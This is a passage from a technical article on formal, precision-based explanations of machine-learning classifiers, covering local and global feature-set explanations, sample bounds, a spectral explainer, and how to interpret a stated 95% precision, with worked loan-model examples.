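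At the end of the path, the method checks the precision of the chosen features by querying $f$ on random matching inputs. If the precision is too low, it returns nothing, so users will usually know when the method has failed on their instance.

The length guarantee is much weaker than "polynomial" suggests. A theorem of Clifford Smyth from 2002 implies that some tree of depth $O(\bar C^2/\alpha^9)$ disagrees with $f$ on at most a share $\alpha$ of inputs. The tree that the method follows may need a depth of the order of (that depth divided by $\alpha$) cubed, which comes to

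$$\frac{\bar C^6}{\alpha^{30}}.$$

For the loan model with $\alpha = 0.0025$, the bound is about $10^{79}$ features, ignoring constants, and the model has four. It is a theoretical achievement that the bound doesn't grow with $d$, but the bound is too large to usefully limit the length of an explanation for any real model. The paper has no experiments measuring explanation length in practice, and Koriche and colleagues consider the running time prohibitive.

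A guarantee that averages over instances can also hold when the method fails on the instances that matter. Suppose a model outputs "yes" only when ten particular features are all present. An input that lacks one of them needs only that feature as its explanation, while the one combination in 1,024 that gets a "yes" needs all ten. The average certificate complexity is 1.009. With $\eta = 0.01$, the method could fail on every "yes" and still satisfy its guarantee. Being allowed to fail on a small fraction of inputs is also how the method avoids the hardness results. In the SAT construction, the instance that is hard to explain is a single input among $2^{10{,}185}$, so a random draw will almost never pick it.

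### Monotone models

Better guarantees are possible if $f$ is monotone, as the loan model is. A classic algorithm by Dana Angluin then needs at most one query per feature to find a sufficient reason for any instance. For an approved applicant, it runs the usual deletion procedure on the features that the applicant has, and tests each deletion by querying the model on an applicant who has only the remaining features. If the model approves this worst case, it also approves every other applicant who has those features. For the loan applicant with all four features, the algorithm deletes History and then Job, but has to keep LowDebt and Income.

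The result is also short. Let $k$ be the largest value of $C(f,x)$ over all inputs. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022) point out in *Certification with an NP oracle* that every subset-minimal sufficient reason in a monotone model has at most $k$ features. In other models, a subset-minimal reason can include a constant fraction of the features even when $k$ is only about $\log d$.

When $d$ is large and $k$ is small, one query per feature is wasteful. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022) reduced the number to $O(k^8 \log d)$ in *The Query Complexity of Certification*. Gupta and Manoj (2022) then reduced it to $O(k \log d)$ in *An Optimal Algorithm for Certifying Monotone Functions*, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. These guarantees hold for every instance without exception, so they do not depend on $D$.

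These guarantees require the model to be monotone and the algorithm to choose its own queries. Without monotonicity, the number of queries must grow at least as fast as $2^k$, and the same is true for monotone models if the algorithm sees only random labelled inputs. The guarantee also compares the explanation with the worst case over all inputs. Finding the shortest explanation for one particular $x$ may take on the order of $\binom{d}{k}$ queries even in a monotone model, which is 230,300 for $d = 50$ features and $k = 4$.

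Someone who has the model's full description and a fast logic solver can drop the assumption of monotonicity. *Certification with an NP oracle* gives an algorithm that, with high probability, finds a sufficient reason of size $O(k^5)$ for every $x$. Under standard assumptions, though, finding a reason close to the shortest for each $x$ remains infeasible even if every call to the solver is instant.

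### Learning a short rule from labelled inputs

The 2024 method needs less access to the model than any of these. It takes labeled inputs drawn from $D$, which can be any distribution over yes/no features. Koriche and colleagues use these inputs to learn a rule with at most $k$ conditions: IF $z$ agrees with $x$ on $S$, THEN predict $f(x)$, ELSE predict the other label.

A constraint solver (a program that searches for the best solution under a list of conditions) chooses $S$. One yes/no variable per feature records whether $S$ contains that feature, and one per sample records whether the rule gets that sample wrong. The solver minimises the number of samples the rule gets wrong. This problem is NP-hard, but solvers can hopefully handle it in practice for short rules.

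Let $L(S)$ be the rule's overall error, the probability that it mislabels a random input from $D$. There are at most about $d^k$ candidate rules, so Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound again give a sample size. With confidence $1-\delta$, the chosen rule has an overall error within $\epsilon$ of the best possible for $x$ if the number of samples is

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{2}{\epsilon^2}\Big(k \ln d + \ln\frac{2}{\delta}\Big).$$

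For 60 features, five conditions, a tolerance of 0.05 and 95% confidence, this comes to 19,329 samples. The same samples can be reused for many instances, but the confidence then applies to each instance separately.

Koriche and colleagues compared the method with Anchors on 25 datasets, using neural networks as the models. After they converted the data to yes/no features, there were 60 features on average. They explained 100 instances per dataset with up to five conditions learned from 1,000 samples, and measured precision under the uniform distribution. They also tried a faster version of the solver's task, which counts only one kind of mistake: matching inputs with the wrong label. These are some of the average precision errors:

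| Dataset | Full version | Faster version | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| iris | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| bank marketing | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| credit approval | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.97 |
| adult census | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| nomao | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| primary tumor | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.96 |

The full version had a lower error than Anchors on all 25 datasets, but some of the differences are too large to be a fair measure of the two search methods. An error of 0.97 means that almost every matching input got a different label from $x$. Koriche and colleagues explain that Anchors sometimes returned a rule for a label other than $f(x)$, which looks more like a fault in the software or its setup than a poor choice of features. Anchors' perturbations may also have differed from the uniform distribution, as in the earlier tests.

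However, the full version's average precision reached 95%, a typical threshold, on only three of the 25 datasets. With five features and a uniform $D$, many of these networks may have no more precise explanation.

Anchors took less than a second per explanation. The full version had a 60-second limit and averaged about 60 seconds on 16 datasets, so the solver must have run out of time on nearly every instance in those datasets. In such cases it returns the best rule it has found, which may not be within $\epsilon$ of the best possible.

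### Overall error, coverage and precision

The sample bound concerns the rule's overall error, but someone reading the explanation wants its precision. The rule can go wrong in two ways. It can apply to an input that has a different label, or it can fail to apply to an input that has the same label as $x$:

$$L(S) = \Pr\big[z_S = x_S,\; f(z) \ne f(x)\big] + \Pr\big[z_S \ne x_S,\; f(z) = f(x)\big].$$

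The first term is the coverage times the precision error. The second can't be negative, so dividing by the coverage gives

$$1 - \mathrm{prec}(S) \;\le\; \frac{L(S)}{\Pr[z_S = x_S]}.$$

This holds for every $x$ and every $D$, but it's useful only if the coverage is not too small. Suppose a model predicts "yes" only when ten features are all present, and we explain a "yes" with three of them under the uniform distribution. The rule predicts "yes" for one input in eight, and the model for one in 1,024, so the overall error is $1/8 - 1/1024 \approx 0.124$. But the precision error is 0.992, because the model predicts "yes" for only one in 128 of the inputs that match the three features. No other rule with three conditions or fewer has a lower overall error for this instance, so a perfect solver would return this explanation.

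Overall error can also be too pessimistic. For the loan applicant with all four features, {Income} wrongly approves two of the 16 possible applicants. {Income, LowDebt} makes no wrong approvals, but it wrongly rejects the two applicants who have an income and a job but high debt. Both rules have an overall error of 0.125, so minimising this error does not favour {Income, LowDebt}, which is a sufficient reason, over {Income}, which has precision 0.75.

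Koriche and colleagues warn that a rule's error can grow in this way for individual instances, but they argue in Lemma 1 that the precision error, averaged over random $x$, is at most the rule's overall error. The proof averages over $x$ as Blanc and colleagues do over the leaves of their tree.

That step isn't valid here, because the rule changes with $x$. Its conditions have to be true of $x$ and its conclusion has to be $f(x)$, so different instances get different rules, and their matching inputs no longer divide the input space into separate regions. The ten-feature model gives a counterexample. With $k = 3$ and a perfect solver, the results are:

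| Instance | Share of inputs | Best rule | Overall error | Precision error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has all ten features | 1/1,024 | Three of the ten features, so "yes" | 0.124 | 0.992 |
| Lacks at least one | 1,023/1,024 | No conditions, always "no" | 0.00098 | 0.00098 |
| Average over all inputs | | | 0.00110 | 0.00194 |

The average precision error is almost twice the average overall error, so the lemma fails as stated, and the theorem that combines it with the sample bound has no valid proof. Both averages are tiny in this example because "yes" is so rare. The experiments don't depend on the lemma, since they measured precision directly. The averaging would work if the same feature set were used for every instance, as in the global explanations of Koriche and Bounia, because a fixed set divides the inputs into separate regions.

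The bound with coverage still holds for a single instance, but it requires many samples. Five features have a coverage of $1/32$ under the uniform distribution, so guaranteeing a precision of 0.95 requires an overall error of at most $0.05/32 \approx 0.0016$. Estimating the error that precisely takes about 20 million samples for 60 features. An error that low is also impossible unless roughly one input in 32 has the same label as $x$, because otherwise the rule must either miss many inputs with that label or apply to many with the other label. Someone who can query the model would do better to take the set the solver returns and test it on 59 fresh matching inputs.

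### Sparse linear explanations

The coverage of a short explanation doesn't have to be small if $D$ stays close to $x$. In their 2026 paper, Koriche and colleagues use the distance-decay distribution described earlier, under which each feature independently keeps its value in $x$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-\sigma})$. A set of $k$ features therefore has coverage $1/(1+e^{-\sigma})^k$, and dividing by the coverage means multiplying by

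$$(1+e^{-\sigma})^k.$$

With three features, this factor is $2^3 = 8$ at $\sigma = 0$, where the distribution is uniform, and about 1.46 at $\sigma = 2$. With five features, it falls from 32 to about 1.9.

The explanation is now a weighted sum. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Regression Models*, had introduced explanations of this form for models that predict a number, and the 2026 paper covers classifiers as well. Every feature is $+1$ or $-1$, one constant feature serves as an intercept, and the model's output lies between $-1$ and $+1$. An explanation is a list of weights $w$ that meets two conditions:

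- At most $k$ of the weights are not zero.
- The weighted sum is exactly right for the instance, so $w \cdot x = f(x)$. Koriche and colleagues call this anchoring (it has nothing to do with the Anchors method).

In one of their examples, a model sets an applicant's interest rate at 8%. The explanation has two terms: a low debt ratio lowers the rate by 3 points, and a short credit history raises it by 11. A feature set could name both features but not the direction or size of their effects.

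An input $z$ matches a linear explanation if it has the same weighted sum as $x$. If the weights can't cancel out, this happens only when $z$ agrees with $x$ on all the weighted features, so the explanation works like an ordinary feature set. Cancellation lets more inputs match. For example, if two features have equal weights and $x has only the first, an input that has the second instead also matches.

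The error of a prediction $a$ when the true output is $b$ is $(a-b)^2/4$, which is 1 for two opposite labels. The overall error $F(w)$, called the fidelity error, is the average error of the weighted sum as a prediction of $f(z)$, over all $z$ from $D$. The relevance error $R(w)$ is the average error of predicting $f(x)$ for the inputs that match. For a classifier, it is the precision error, except that "match" has the new meaning. Koriche and colleagues prove that, for every $x$,

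$$R(w) \;\le\; (1+e^{-\sigma})^k\, F(w).$$

The argument is the same as for rules. On matching inputs, anchoring makes the weighted sum equal to $f(x)$, so its errors there are exactly the errors that count towards $R(w)$. These errors contribute at most $F(w)$, so $R(w)$ is at most $F(w)$ divided by the share of inputs that match. The calculation still works if we keep the features but discard the weights, so for a classifier, it also bounds the precision error of an ordinary feature-subset explanation.

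As with rules, a perfectly good explanation can have a high overall error. Suppose that a model approves exactly those applicants who have both an income and low debt. These two features are a sufficient reason for an approval. But under the uniform distribution, the best anchored sum,

$$-\tfrac13 + \tfrac23\,\text{Income} + \tfrac23\,\text{LowDebt},$$

has an overall error of $1/12$, because no weighted sum can reproduce an "and" exactly. The two features have coverage $1/4$, so the bound allows a precision error of up to $1/3$ when the true value is zero.

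### Finding the weights

Koriche and colleagues give two ways to fit the weights to $m$ random neighbours of $x$, labelled by querying the model. The exact method uses mixed integer programming, in which a solver chooses the features and their weights together. It also keeps every weight between $-1$ and $+1$. With confidence $1-\delta$, the true overall error of every such explanation is at most $\epsilon$ above its error on the sample if

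$$m \;\ge\; \frac{(k+1)^4}{4\epsilon^2}\Big(16 \ln(2d) + \ln\frac{2}{\delta}\Big).$$

For 100 features, $k = 5$, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, that is about 2.9 million queries. The bound covers all the explanations at once, so it still applies if the solver runs out of time and returns a suboptimal one.

The other method, iterative hard thresholding, is much faster. It starts with the constant prediction $f(x)$ and repeats two steps. First it adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error on the sample. Then it replaces the result with the closest list of weights that is anchored and has at most $k$ non-zero entries. It runs in polynomial time, but its guarantee is weak. Before applying the coverage factor, the error may be up to $1 + 81k\cosh^2(\sigma/2)$ times the best possible, which is about 516 times for $k = 5$ and $\sigma = 1$. The number of samples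 it needs also grows quickly as the neighbourhood gets tighter.

In practice, the two methods were almost equally accurate. Koriche and colleagues tested them on neural networks for 16 datasets, half of them classification tasks, with ten instances each, $k = 5$, $\sigma = 1$ and 5,000 samples. The fast method's error on the sample matched the exact method's to three decimal places on 12 datasets and was at most 6% higher on the others. It took at most 0.14 seconds on average, even with 1,652 features. The exact solver proved its answer optimal for every instance with up to 69 features, but for only two of the 60 instances with 149 or more. On those larger instances, it usually reached its two-minute limit.

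They compared both methods with LIME and MAPLE. MAPLE also fits a weighted sum near $x$, but it measures how near a sample is by how often a random forest puts it in the same leaf as $x$. MAPLE doesn't limit the number of features, and on one dataset it used about 600 on average. LIME used only five features, but in all 160 cases its sum gave the wrong value for $x$ itself.

The table shows the average results on four of the classification datasets. The "guaranteed limit" is the exact method's overall error multiplied by 4.79, the factor for $k = 5$ and $\sigma = 1$:

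| Dataset | Overall error, exact method | Guaranteed limit on relevance error | Relevance error, exact method | Relevance error, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| credit approval | 0.107 | 0.51 | 0.007 | 0.043 |
| musk | 0.127 | 0.61 | 0.102 | 0.133 |
| adult | 0.152 | 0.73 | 0.094 | 0.136 |
| nomao | 0.227 | none (above 1) | 0.225 | 0.405 |

The bound does not guarantee a precision of even 50% on any of the eight classification datasets, but the measured precision of the exact method was much higher, averaging between 77% and 99%. A larger $\sigma$ tightens the bound, but it also makes high precision easier to reach with any set of features, even an empty one.

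LIME often had a lower overall error than the exact method, which is possible because its explanation doesn't have to be correct on $x$. But LIME's relevance error was higher on 15 of the 16 datasets and equal on the other. On the four datasets where Koriche and colleagues varied the sample size, LIME had a higher relevance error even with 100,000 samples than either of their methods had with 100.

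## Can one short feature set explain the whole model?

The methods so far choose a new feature set for each decision. A regulator who wants to know which few features matter to the model's decisions in general could instead ask for a single set that works well on average. This problem is easier in one important way, because adding a feature never lowers the average precision, even though it can lower the precision for a single decision.

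### From one decision to all of them

Write $\mathrm{prec}_x(S)$ for the precision of $S$ as an explanation of the input $x$. The global precision of $S$ is the average over inputs drawn from $D$:

$$G(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\mathrm{prec}_x(S)\big].$$

Equivalently, $G(S)$ is the probability that the model gives the same label to an input $x$ drawn from $D$ and a second input drawn to agree with $x$ on $S$.

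As an explanation of one approval, {Income} means "this applicant has an income", but as a global explanation it stands for the question "does this applicant have an income?", asked about every applicant. The answers to $k$ yes/no questions sort the inputs into $2^k$ groups, and global precision is high when most inputs within each group get the same label.

The loan model approves anyone with an income and either low debt or a job. If all 16 possible applicants are equally likely, {Income} has these local precisions:

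| Applicants | Share of all applicants | Precision of {Income} |
|---|---|---|
| No income, refused | 0.5 | 1 |
| Income, approved | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| Income, refused | 0.125 | 0.25 |

The weighted average is 0.8125. In general, if a share $p$ of a group gets a "yes", the average precision in that group is $p^2 + (1-p)^2$.

Someone who knows the more common label in each group can predict the model better than this. Predicting approval for everyone with an income and refusal for everyone else is right for 14 of the 16 applicants, or 87.5%. With two labels, the error rate of such predictions is always between half the global precision error and the full error. But the feature set lists only which features to check, so the reader has to get the common labels separately.

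### Why averaging restores order

These are the global precisions of some sets in the loan model:

| Feature set | Global precision |
|---|---|
| ∅ or {History} | 0.531 |
| {LowDebt} or {Job} | 0.563 |
| {LowDebt, Job} | 0.625 |
| {Income} | 0.813 |
| {Income, LowDebt} or {Income, Job} | 0.875 |
| {Income, LowDebt, Job} | 1 |

No addition lowers the figure, and *Unifying Formal Explanations* proves that this is true for every model and every distribution. For two labels and a yes/no feature, the proof takes a few lines. Take a group in which a share $p$ of inputs gets a "yes". The new feature splits the group into two parts with weights $q$ and $1-q$, whose shares of "yes" are $p_1$ and $p_0$. Since $p = qp_1 + (1-q)p_0$, the average precision in the group changes by

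$$2\big[q p_1^2 + (1-q) p_0^2 - p^2\big] = 2q(1-q)(p_1 - p_0)^2,$$

which is never negative.

Individual precisions can still fall, but gains in others always at least make up for the losses. As in the first section, adding Job to {Income} lowers the precision from 0.75 to 0.5 for approved applicants without a job. But it raises the precision from 0.75 to 1 for approved applicants with a job, and from 0.25 to 0.5 for refused applicants with an income.

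If the features are independent, global precision is also supermodular, meaning that adding a feature raises it at least as much when more features are already present. For example, adding LowDebt raises global precision by 0.031 from the empty set, by 0.0625 from {Income}, and by 0.125 from {Income, Job}.

The squared difference $(p_1 - p_0)^2$ explains the pattern. Among applicants with an income, low debt raises the approval rate from 0.5 to 1, so the squared difference is 0.25. If we also know whether an applicant has a job, the difference is 0 for those with a job and 1 for those without, so the average squared difference is 0.5. The average of the squares is never less than the square of the average, so extra knowledge never reduces the gain.

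This can fail without independence. Suppose another bank approves exactly the people with an income, and income and a long credit history tend to go together. Of its applicants, 30% have both, 40% have neither, 10% have only an income and 20% have only a long history. Knowing an applicant's credit history raises global precision from 0.52 to 0.60 if we know nothing else, but doesn't raise it if we already know whether they have an income.

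### Deletion works again

Global precision never falls when a feature is added, so deleting one feature at a time reaches a subset-minimal set at every threshold, not only at $\tau = 1$. In the loan model with $\tau = 0.8$, the procedure can delete History, LowDebt and Job in turn, then stop at {Income}.

Each step requires the global precision of a few feature sets. For a decision tree with independent features, a program can compute this precision exactly by going through all pairs of leaves. For an empirical distribution, the program can compute it for any model by labeling each row once and comparing all pairs of rows. *Unifying Formal Explanations* concludes that finding a subset-minimal global explanation takes polynomial time in both cases.

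At $\tau = 1$ there is only one subset-minimal explanation, and it lists every feature that ever affects the label. At lower thresholds there can be very many. For example, if a model takes a majority vote of 15 features, all sets of eight features have the same global precision, and a suitable threshold makes all 6,435 of them subset-minimal. The procedure then returns an arbitrary one.

In the result for empirical distributions, precision can be inflated because every row matches itself. Suppose a table has 1,000 rows, half with each label, and ten balanced yes/no features that the model ignores. Few rows agree on all ten, so these features would have a global precision of about 0.82 on the table, although the true figure is 0.5. The estimator of Dasgupta and colleagues leaves out each row's match with itself, so features don't score higher merely for distinguishing rows.

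### When greedy selection can be trusted

A subset-minimal set may still be longer than necessary. To look for the smallest, one can start from the empty set and repeatedly add the feature that raises global precision most. How well this greedy method does depends on how much a feature's value grows as others join it. Let

$$R = \max_i \frac{\text{gain from adding feature } i \text{ last}}{\text{gain from adding feature } i \text{ first}}.$$

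In the loan model without History, $R = 0.125/0.03125 = 4$, because of LowDebt and Job. *Greed is Still Good* (2018) defines the curvature of a supermodular function as $1 - 1/R$ and proves that, for a fixed size, greedy selection achieves at least $1/R$ of the best possible value. In this model, greedy selection therefore achieves at least a quarter of the best possible improvement over the empty set.

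For a fixed threshold, *Unifying Formal Explanations* bounds the ratio of the greedy set's length to that of the smallest set. The bound is on the order of $R$ plus a logarithmic term. The paper's printed formula inverts the ratio in $R$, which would make the bound smallest when greedy selection performs worst.

The paper also argues that removing all redundant features makes $R$ finite, on the grounds that a feature with no gain on its own must be redundant. This is wrong for the earlier model that outputs "yes" when exactly one of two features is present. Neither feature has any gain alone, but neither is redundant, so $R$ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

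The bound also assumes an empirical distribution whose features are independent, which is rare. If 20 yes/no features all vary and are exactly independent, every combination has positive probability, so the table must have at least 1,048,576 rows. The polynomial-time result for subset-minimal sets requires neither a finite $R$ nor independence, so it is the more robust of the paper's positive results.

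### Writing a classifier as a sum

Koriche and Bounia avoid greedy selection by rewriting the classifier so that the global precision of every set can be read off a single list of numbers. Code each yes/no feature as $+1$ or $-1$, and each label likewise. With equal weight on all inputs, every classifier is then a unique weighted sum of products of features, called its Fourier expansion. For the loan model, with $I$, $L$ and $J$ for Income, LowDebt and Job, it is

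$$f = \tfrac14\big(-1 + 3I + L + J + IL + IJ - LJ - ILJ\big).$$

The terms add up to $+1$, an approval, for an applicant with all three features, and to $-1$ for one with an income but neither low debt nor a job.

The number multiplying the product of the features in $T$ is its Fourier coefficient, written $\hat f(T)$. It equals the average of $f(x)$ times that product, so it measures how closely the label follows the product. The squares of the coefficients sum to 1, and *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) suggests thinking of each square as the function's weight on that set of features. In the loan model, Income alone has a weight of $9/16$, and the constant and the six other terms have $1/16$ each.

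Let $W(S)$, the energy of $S$, be the sum of $\hat f(T)^2$ over all $T$ contained in $S$, including the constant term. Its link to global precision takes three steps:

1. Draw $x$, and then $z$ that agrees with $x$ on $S$. The product $f(x)f(z)$ is $+1$ if the labels agree and $-1$ if they differ, so its average is $1 - 2\,\mathrm{err}(S)$, where $\mathrm{err}(S) = 1 - G(S)$.
2. Fix $x$ and average $f(z)$ over $z$. Any term that contains a feature outside $S$ averages to zero, because that feature is as often $+1$ as $-1$, independently of the rest. The terms inside $S$ keep the values they have at $x$.
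3. Multiply what remains by $f(x)$ and average over $x$. Two different products of features are uncorrelated, so only the squares survive, and they add up to $W(S)$.

Therefore

$$\mathrm{err}(S) = \frac{1 - W(S)}{2}.$$

For {Income}, $W = 1/16 + 9/16 = 0.625$ and the error is 0.1875, which matches the global precision of 0.8125 found by counting. Including LowDebt adds the terms $L$ and $IL$, which raises $W$ to 0.75 and global precision to 0.875. Enlarging the set can only add terms, and a new feature combines with more features when the set is already large, so the identity gives another proof of both properties for independent features.

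The same identity holds under other product distributions if we rescale each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature with $c$ values needs $c-1$ functions scaled this way instead of one.

### The spectral explainer

The best explanation of size $k$ is now the set with the most energy. But 50 yes/no features have about $10^{15}$ coefficients, so nobody can estimate them all. Koriche and Bounia proceed as follows:

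1. **Find the large coefficients.** Sort the coefficients into groups by whether their products include feature 1, then split each group by feature 2, and so on. Estimate the total energy of each group and discard any group below a cut-off.
2. **Prune the features.** Add up the energy of all the products of at most $k$ features that include a given feature, and drop the feature if the total is small.
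3. **Select the set.** Try every set of up to $k$ remaining features and return the one with the most energy. This step needs no more queries.

In the loan model, products with Income have a total energy of 0.75 and those without it have 0.25. Both groups are above the cut-off of 0.18, so the search keeps both after the first split. After the split by LowDebt, it keeps only the group with Income and without LowDebt, which has energy 0.625, and it ends with the single coefficient of Income. Because the energies sum to 1, only a few groups can reach the cut-off at any level, however many features there are.

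To estimate a group's energy, the method queries the model on pairs of inputs that share the same later features but have earlier features drawn separately. A fixed table rarely contains such pairs, so this step relies on black-box queries. Rare features can take large values when rescaled, so the method averages the samples in blocks and takes the median of those averages, which limits the effect of a few extreme samples.

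The guarantee from the first section, that the returned set is within $\epsilon$ of the best for its size with probability at least $1-\delta$, holds for any classifier with two labels and any product distribution with full support. The running time is polynomial in $d$, $(ck/\epsilon)^k$ and $\ln(1/\delta)$, so it grows exponentially with the length of the explanation but only polynomially with the number of features. No polynomial-time algorithm can, in general, come close to the shortest explanation of a single decision unless P = NP.

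The constants are large, however. Each block contains about

$$n = \frac{9604\, c^{2k}}{\epsilon^4}$$

samples, and a run makes $(2d+1)\,b\,n$ queries, where $b$, the number of blocks, is usually above 100. For 20 yes/no features, $k = 5$, $\epsilon = 0.35$ and $\delta = 0.1$, that is 3.5 trillion queries. Reducing $\epsilon$ to 0.05 would multiply $n$ by 2,401.

### How it did against greedy selection

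In their experiments, Koriche and Bounia used 1% of the prescribed number of samples, after tests on synthetic models had shown that 0.3% was enough. One synthetic model, the "Synergy Trap", outputs "yes" if a distractor feature is present. Otherwise its output depends on whether the number of ones among $k-1$ other features is odd or even. The empty set has an error of $3/8$, and the distractor alone has an error of $1/4$. Adding the other features doesn't reduce the error further until all of them are included, when it drops to zero.

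Greedy selection picks the distractor, then stops because no single addition helps. It ended with an error of $1/4$ in 28 of the 30 runs with $k \ge 3$. The spectral explainer found the full set in all 40 runs. Another synthetic model depends on whether three features contain an odd or even number of ones, with 5% of its labels flipped. On that model, the spectral explainer found the best set in all 600 runs, while greedy selection found it in only 2%.

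These models were built to defeat greedy selection, and real data did so far less often. Koriche and Bounia trained neural networks on nine datasets with 8 to 20 features, all reduced to yes/no questions, and ran both methods six times for each $k$ from 1 to 5:

| | Spectral explainer | Greedy selection |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the best possible error | 246 of 270 | 211 of 270 |
| Largest gap from the best error | 0.004 | 0.018 |
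| Same explanation in all six runs | 45 of 45 settings | 24 of 45 settings |
| Time for one run at $k = 5$ | 4 to 41 minutes | Under a second |

In the worst case, greedy selection lost less than two percentage points of global precision. The spectral explainer's clearer practical advantage is its stability, because a regulator who runs greedy selection twice may get two different answers.

The measured gaps are also much more informative than the guarantee. With two labels, no set has an error above 0.5, so even the empty set is within 0.35 of the best error when the best error is 0.15 or more. At $k = 5$, the best error was that high on four of the nine datasets.

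These datasets also did not need such an elaborate search. Twenty yes/no features allow about a million inputs, but the spectral explainer made about 35 billion queries at $k = 5$. Koriche and Bounia did label every input to find the best possible error.

The largest synthetic model has 128 features, too many for enumeration, and took 227 seconds at $k = 3$. But one could estimate the global precision of each of the 341,376 sets of three features from random pairs of inputs. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, 257 pairs per set give the same guarantee, for a total of 175 million queries, compared with 14 billion for the spectral explainer. For $k = 5$ at the same $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, the spectral explainer's full query budget is smaller only above about 400 features.

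The method may also be uninformative for real models of that size. Koriche and Bounia report that with around 60 features a run takes several hours, and that the energy is spread over so many features that pruning removes them all. The guarantee then holds only because $\epsilon$ exceeds any possible improvement over the empty set.

### People who are over 31 and under 25

These are some of the best sets of three questions:

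| Dataset | Questions | Global precision |
|---|---|---|
| bank marketing | Housing loan? Call duration above 180? Outcome of previous campaign unknown? | 0.949 |
| adult | Education level above 10? Married? No capital gains? | 0.876 |
| compas (reoffending) | Over 31? More than two prior offences? Under 25? | 0.862 |
| german (credit risk) | No checking account? Loan duration above 18? Savings below 100? | 0.753 |
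| tic-tac-toe | X in the centre? Top left? Bottom left? | 0.674 |

The highest figure is less impressive than it looks because the bank marketing model gives most people the same label. Most of the model's energy is therefore in the constant term, and the empty set already has a high global precision.

The compas questions show a problem with assuming that features are independent. The median age is 31, so under a product distribution roughly half of the people under 25 are also over 31. The global precision of 0.862 therefore includes the model's answers about people who can't exist. In a real population, one of the two age questions would also be partly redundant, so a different set of three might be best.

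Koriche and Bounia leave dependent features to future work. They point to *Learning DNF through Generalized Fourier Representations* (Heidari and Khardon, 2025), which extends the search for large coefficients to Bayesian networks, which describe a distribution by which features depend directly on which others. This would solve only part of the problem, because the identity that expresses global precision as a sum of squares over the subsets of $S$ would also need replacing. That identity implies that global precision is supermodular, and the example of income and credit history shows that it may not be when features are dependent.

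### What the average hides

A global explanation may also be imprecise for the people who most want one. In the loan model, {Income} has a global precision of 0.8125, but its precision is only 0.25 for a refused applicant who has an income, because three quarters of applicants with an income get the loan.

Rare labels make the problem worse. If a model approves one applicant in 1,000, the empty set has a global precision of 0.998 but a precision of 0.001 for each approved applicant. A bank that published only the global figure could claim near-perfect precision for an explanation that contains no features.

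## What may a reader conclude from a short explanation with 95% precision?

Suppose a bank approves a customer's loan and explains, "You have an income and a guarantor", with a stated precision of 95%. If the figure is correct, the model approves about 95% of the applicants drawn from $D$ who have both. The customer can then predict approval for another such applicant and expect to be wrong about one time in 20.

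Precision measures how often the model makes the same decision for inputs that match the explanation, not whether those decisions are good. If the model approves 95 of 100 matching applicants, the precision is 0.95, even if 40 of those 95 never repay.

### Compared with what?

If a model approves 96% of loan applicants, the empty explanation has precision 0.96 for every approval. An explanation with precision 0.95 is then worse than none, because applicants who match it are slightly less likely than average to be approved.

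Short explanations with 95% precision are easy to find when few applicants are refused. Refused applicants make up 4% of the total, so they can be at most $0.04/0.8 = 5\%$ of any group that contains at least 80% of applicants. Any condition that at least 80% of applicants satisfy therefore has a precision of at least 0.95 as an explanation of an approval. If that many applicants gave a phone number, "You gave us a phone number" would qualify, even if every refused applicant gave one too.

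For one of the few refused applicants, the same 0.95 is impressive, because the empty explanation of a refusal has precision 0.04. To allow for the base rate, a reader can calculate how much the explanation reduces the rate of exceptions:

$$\frac{\mathrm{prec}(S) - \mathrm{prec}(\varnothing)}{1 - \mathrm{prec}(\varnothing)}.$$

For an explanation with precision 0.95, this gives:

| Share of all inputs with the same label as $x$ | Reduction in the rate of exceptions |
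|---|---|
| 4% | 95% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 90% | 50% |
| 94% | 17% |
| 96% | −25% |

Ribeiro and colleagues' published example rules for tabular data come from models trained on balanced data, in which both labels were equally common. A precision of 95% is probably a large improvement for those models, but it might be no improvement for a fraud detector that clears 99% of transactions.

### Subgroups and new populations

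Suppose a model approves everyone with an income except people under 21, who make up 5% of the applicants with an income. The explanation {Income} has precision 0.95 overall but 0 for people under 21. A 20-year-old who hears that an older colleague got a loan "because of the income" would wrongly conclude that their own income is enough to get one.

In general, if a group makes up a share $w$ of the matching inputs, the precision within that group can be as low as

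$$1 - \frac{1-\mathrm{prec}(S)}{w},$$

or zero if this is negative. With an overall precision of 0.95, a group that makes up half of the matching inputs has a precision of at least 0.9. For a fifth of them the minimum is 0.75, for a tenth it is 0.5, and for a twentieth there is no guarantee at all.

Random tests can easily miss a small group. If people under 21 were only 1% of the matching applicants, {Income} would pass the 59-query test 55% of the time, even though the model refuses all of them. An auditor worried about a particular group should draw matching inputs from that group. In this example, the first such query would reveal the problem.

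The same arithmetic covers a change in the population. Let $D'$ be the new distribution, and suppose that, among the matching inputs, none is more than $r$ times as likely as before. The exceptions can then be at most $r$ times as common:

$$1 - \mathrm{prec}_{D'}(S) \;\le\; r\,\big(1-\mathrm{prec}_D(S)\big).$$

Suppose the bank opens a branch at a university, and people under 21 rise from 5% to 15% of the applicants with an income. Then $r$ is 3 and the precision falls to 0.85, the lowest value the bound allows. If the new branch attracted pensioners instead, the precision would rise. A larger number of matching applicants does not change the precision if the mix stays the same.

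The bound is useful only to someone who can put an upper limit on $r$. For a precision of 0.95, it guarantees nothing once $r$ reaches 20, and $r$ is infinite if the new population includes matching inputs that never occurred before. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore advise that the faithfulness of explanations may need reassessing in each new setting.

### What the list leaves out

A reader also can't conclude that features missing from an explanation didn't matter. Suppose that a bank's model approves applicants who have an income and are either male or have low debt. It refuses a woman who has an income and high debt, but would have approved a man with the same finances. If men with an income make up 5% of high-debt applicants, the explanation "you have high debt" has precision 0.95, even though it doesn't mention her sex.

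The explanation {woman, high debt} has precision 1 and would reveal the discrimination. But a method built to find the shortest explanation with a precision of at least 0.95 would return {high debt} instead.

The bank may also be able to choose between equally good explanations. For a man with an income and low debt, {Income, male} and {Income, LowDebt} both have two features and precision 1, so a bank that wanted to look fair could always report the second.

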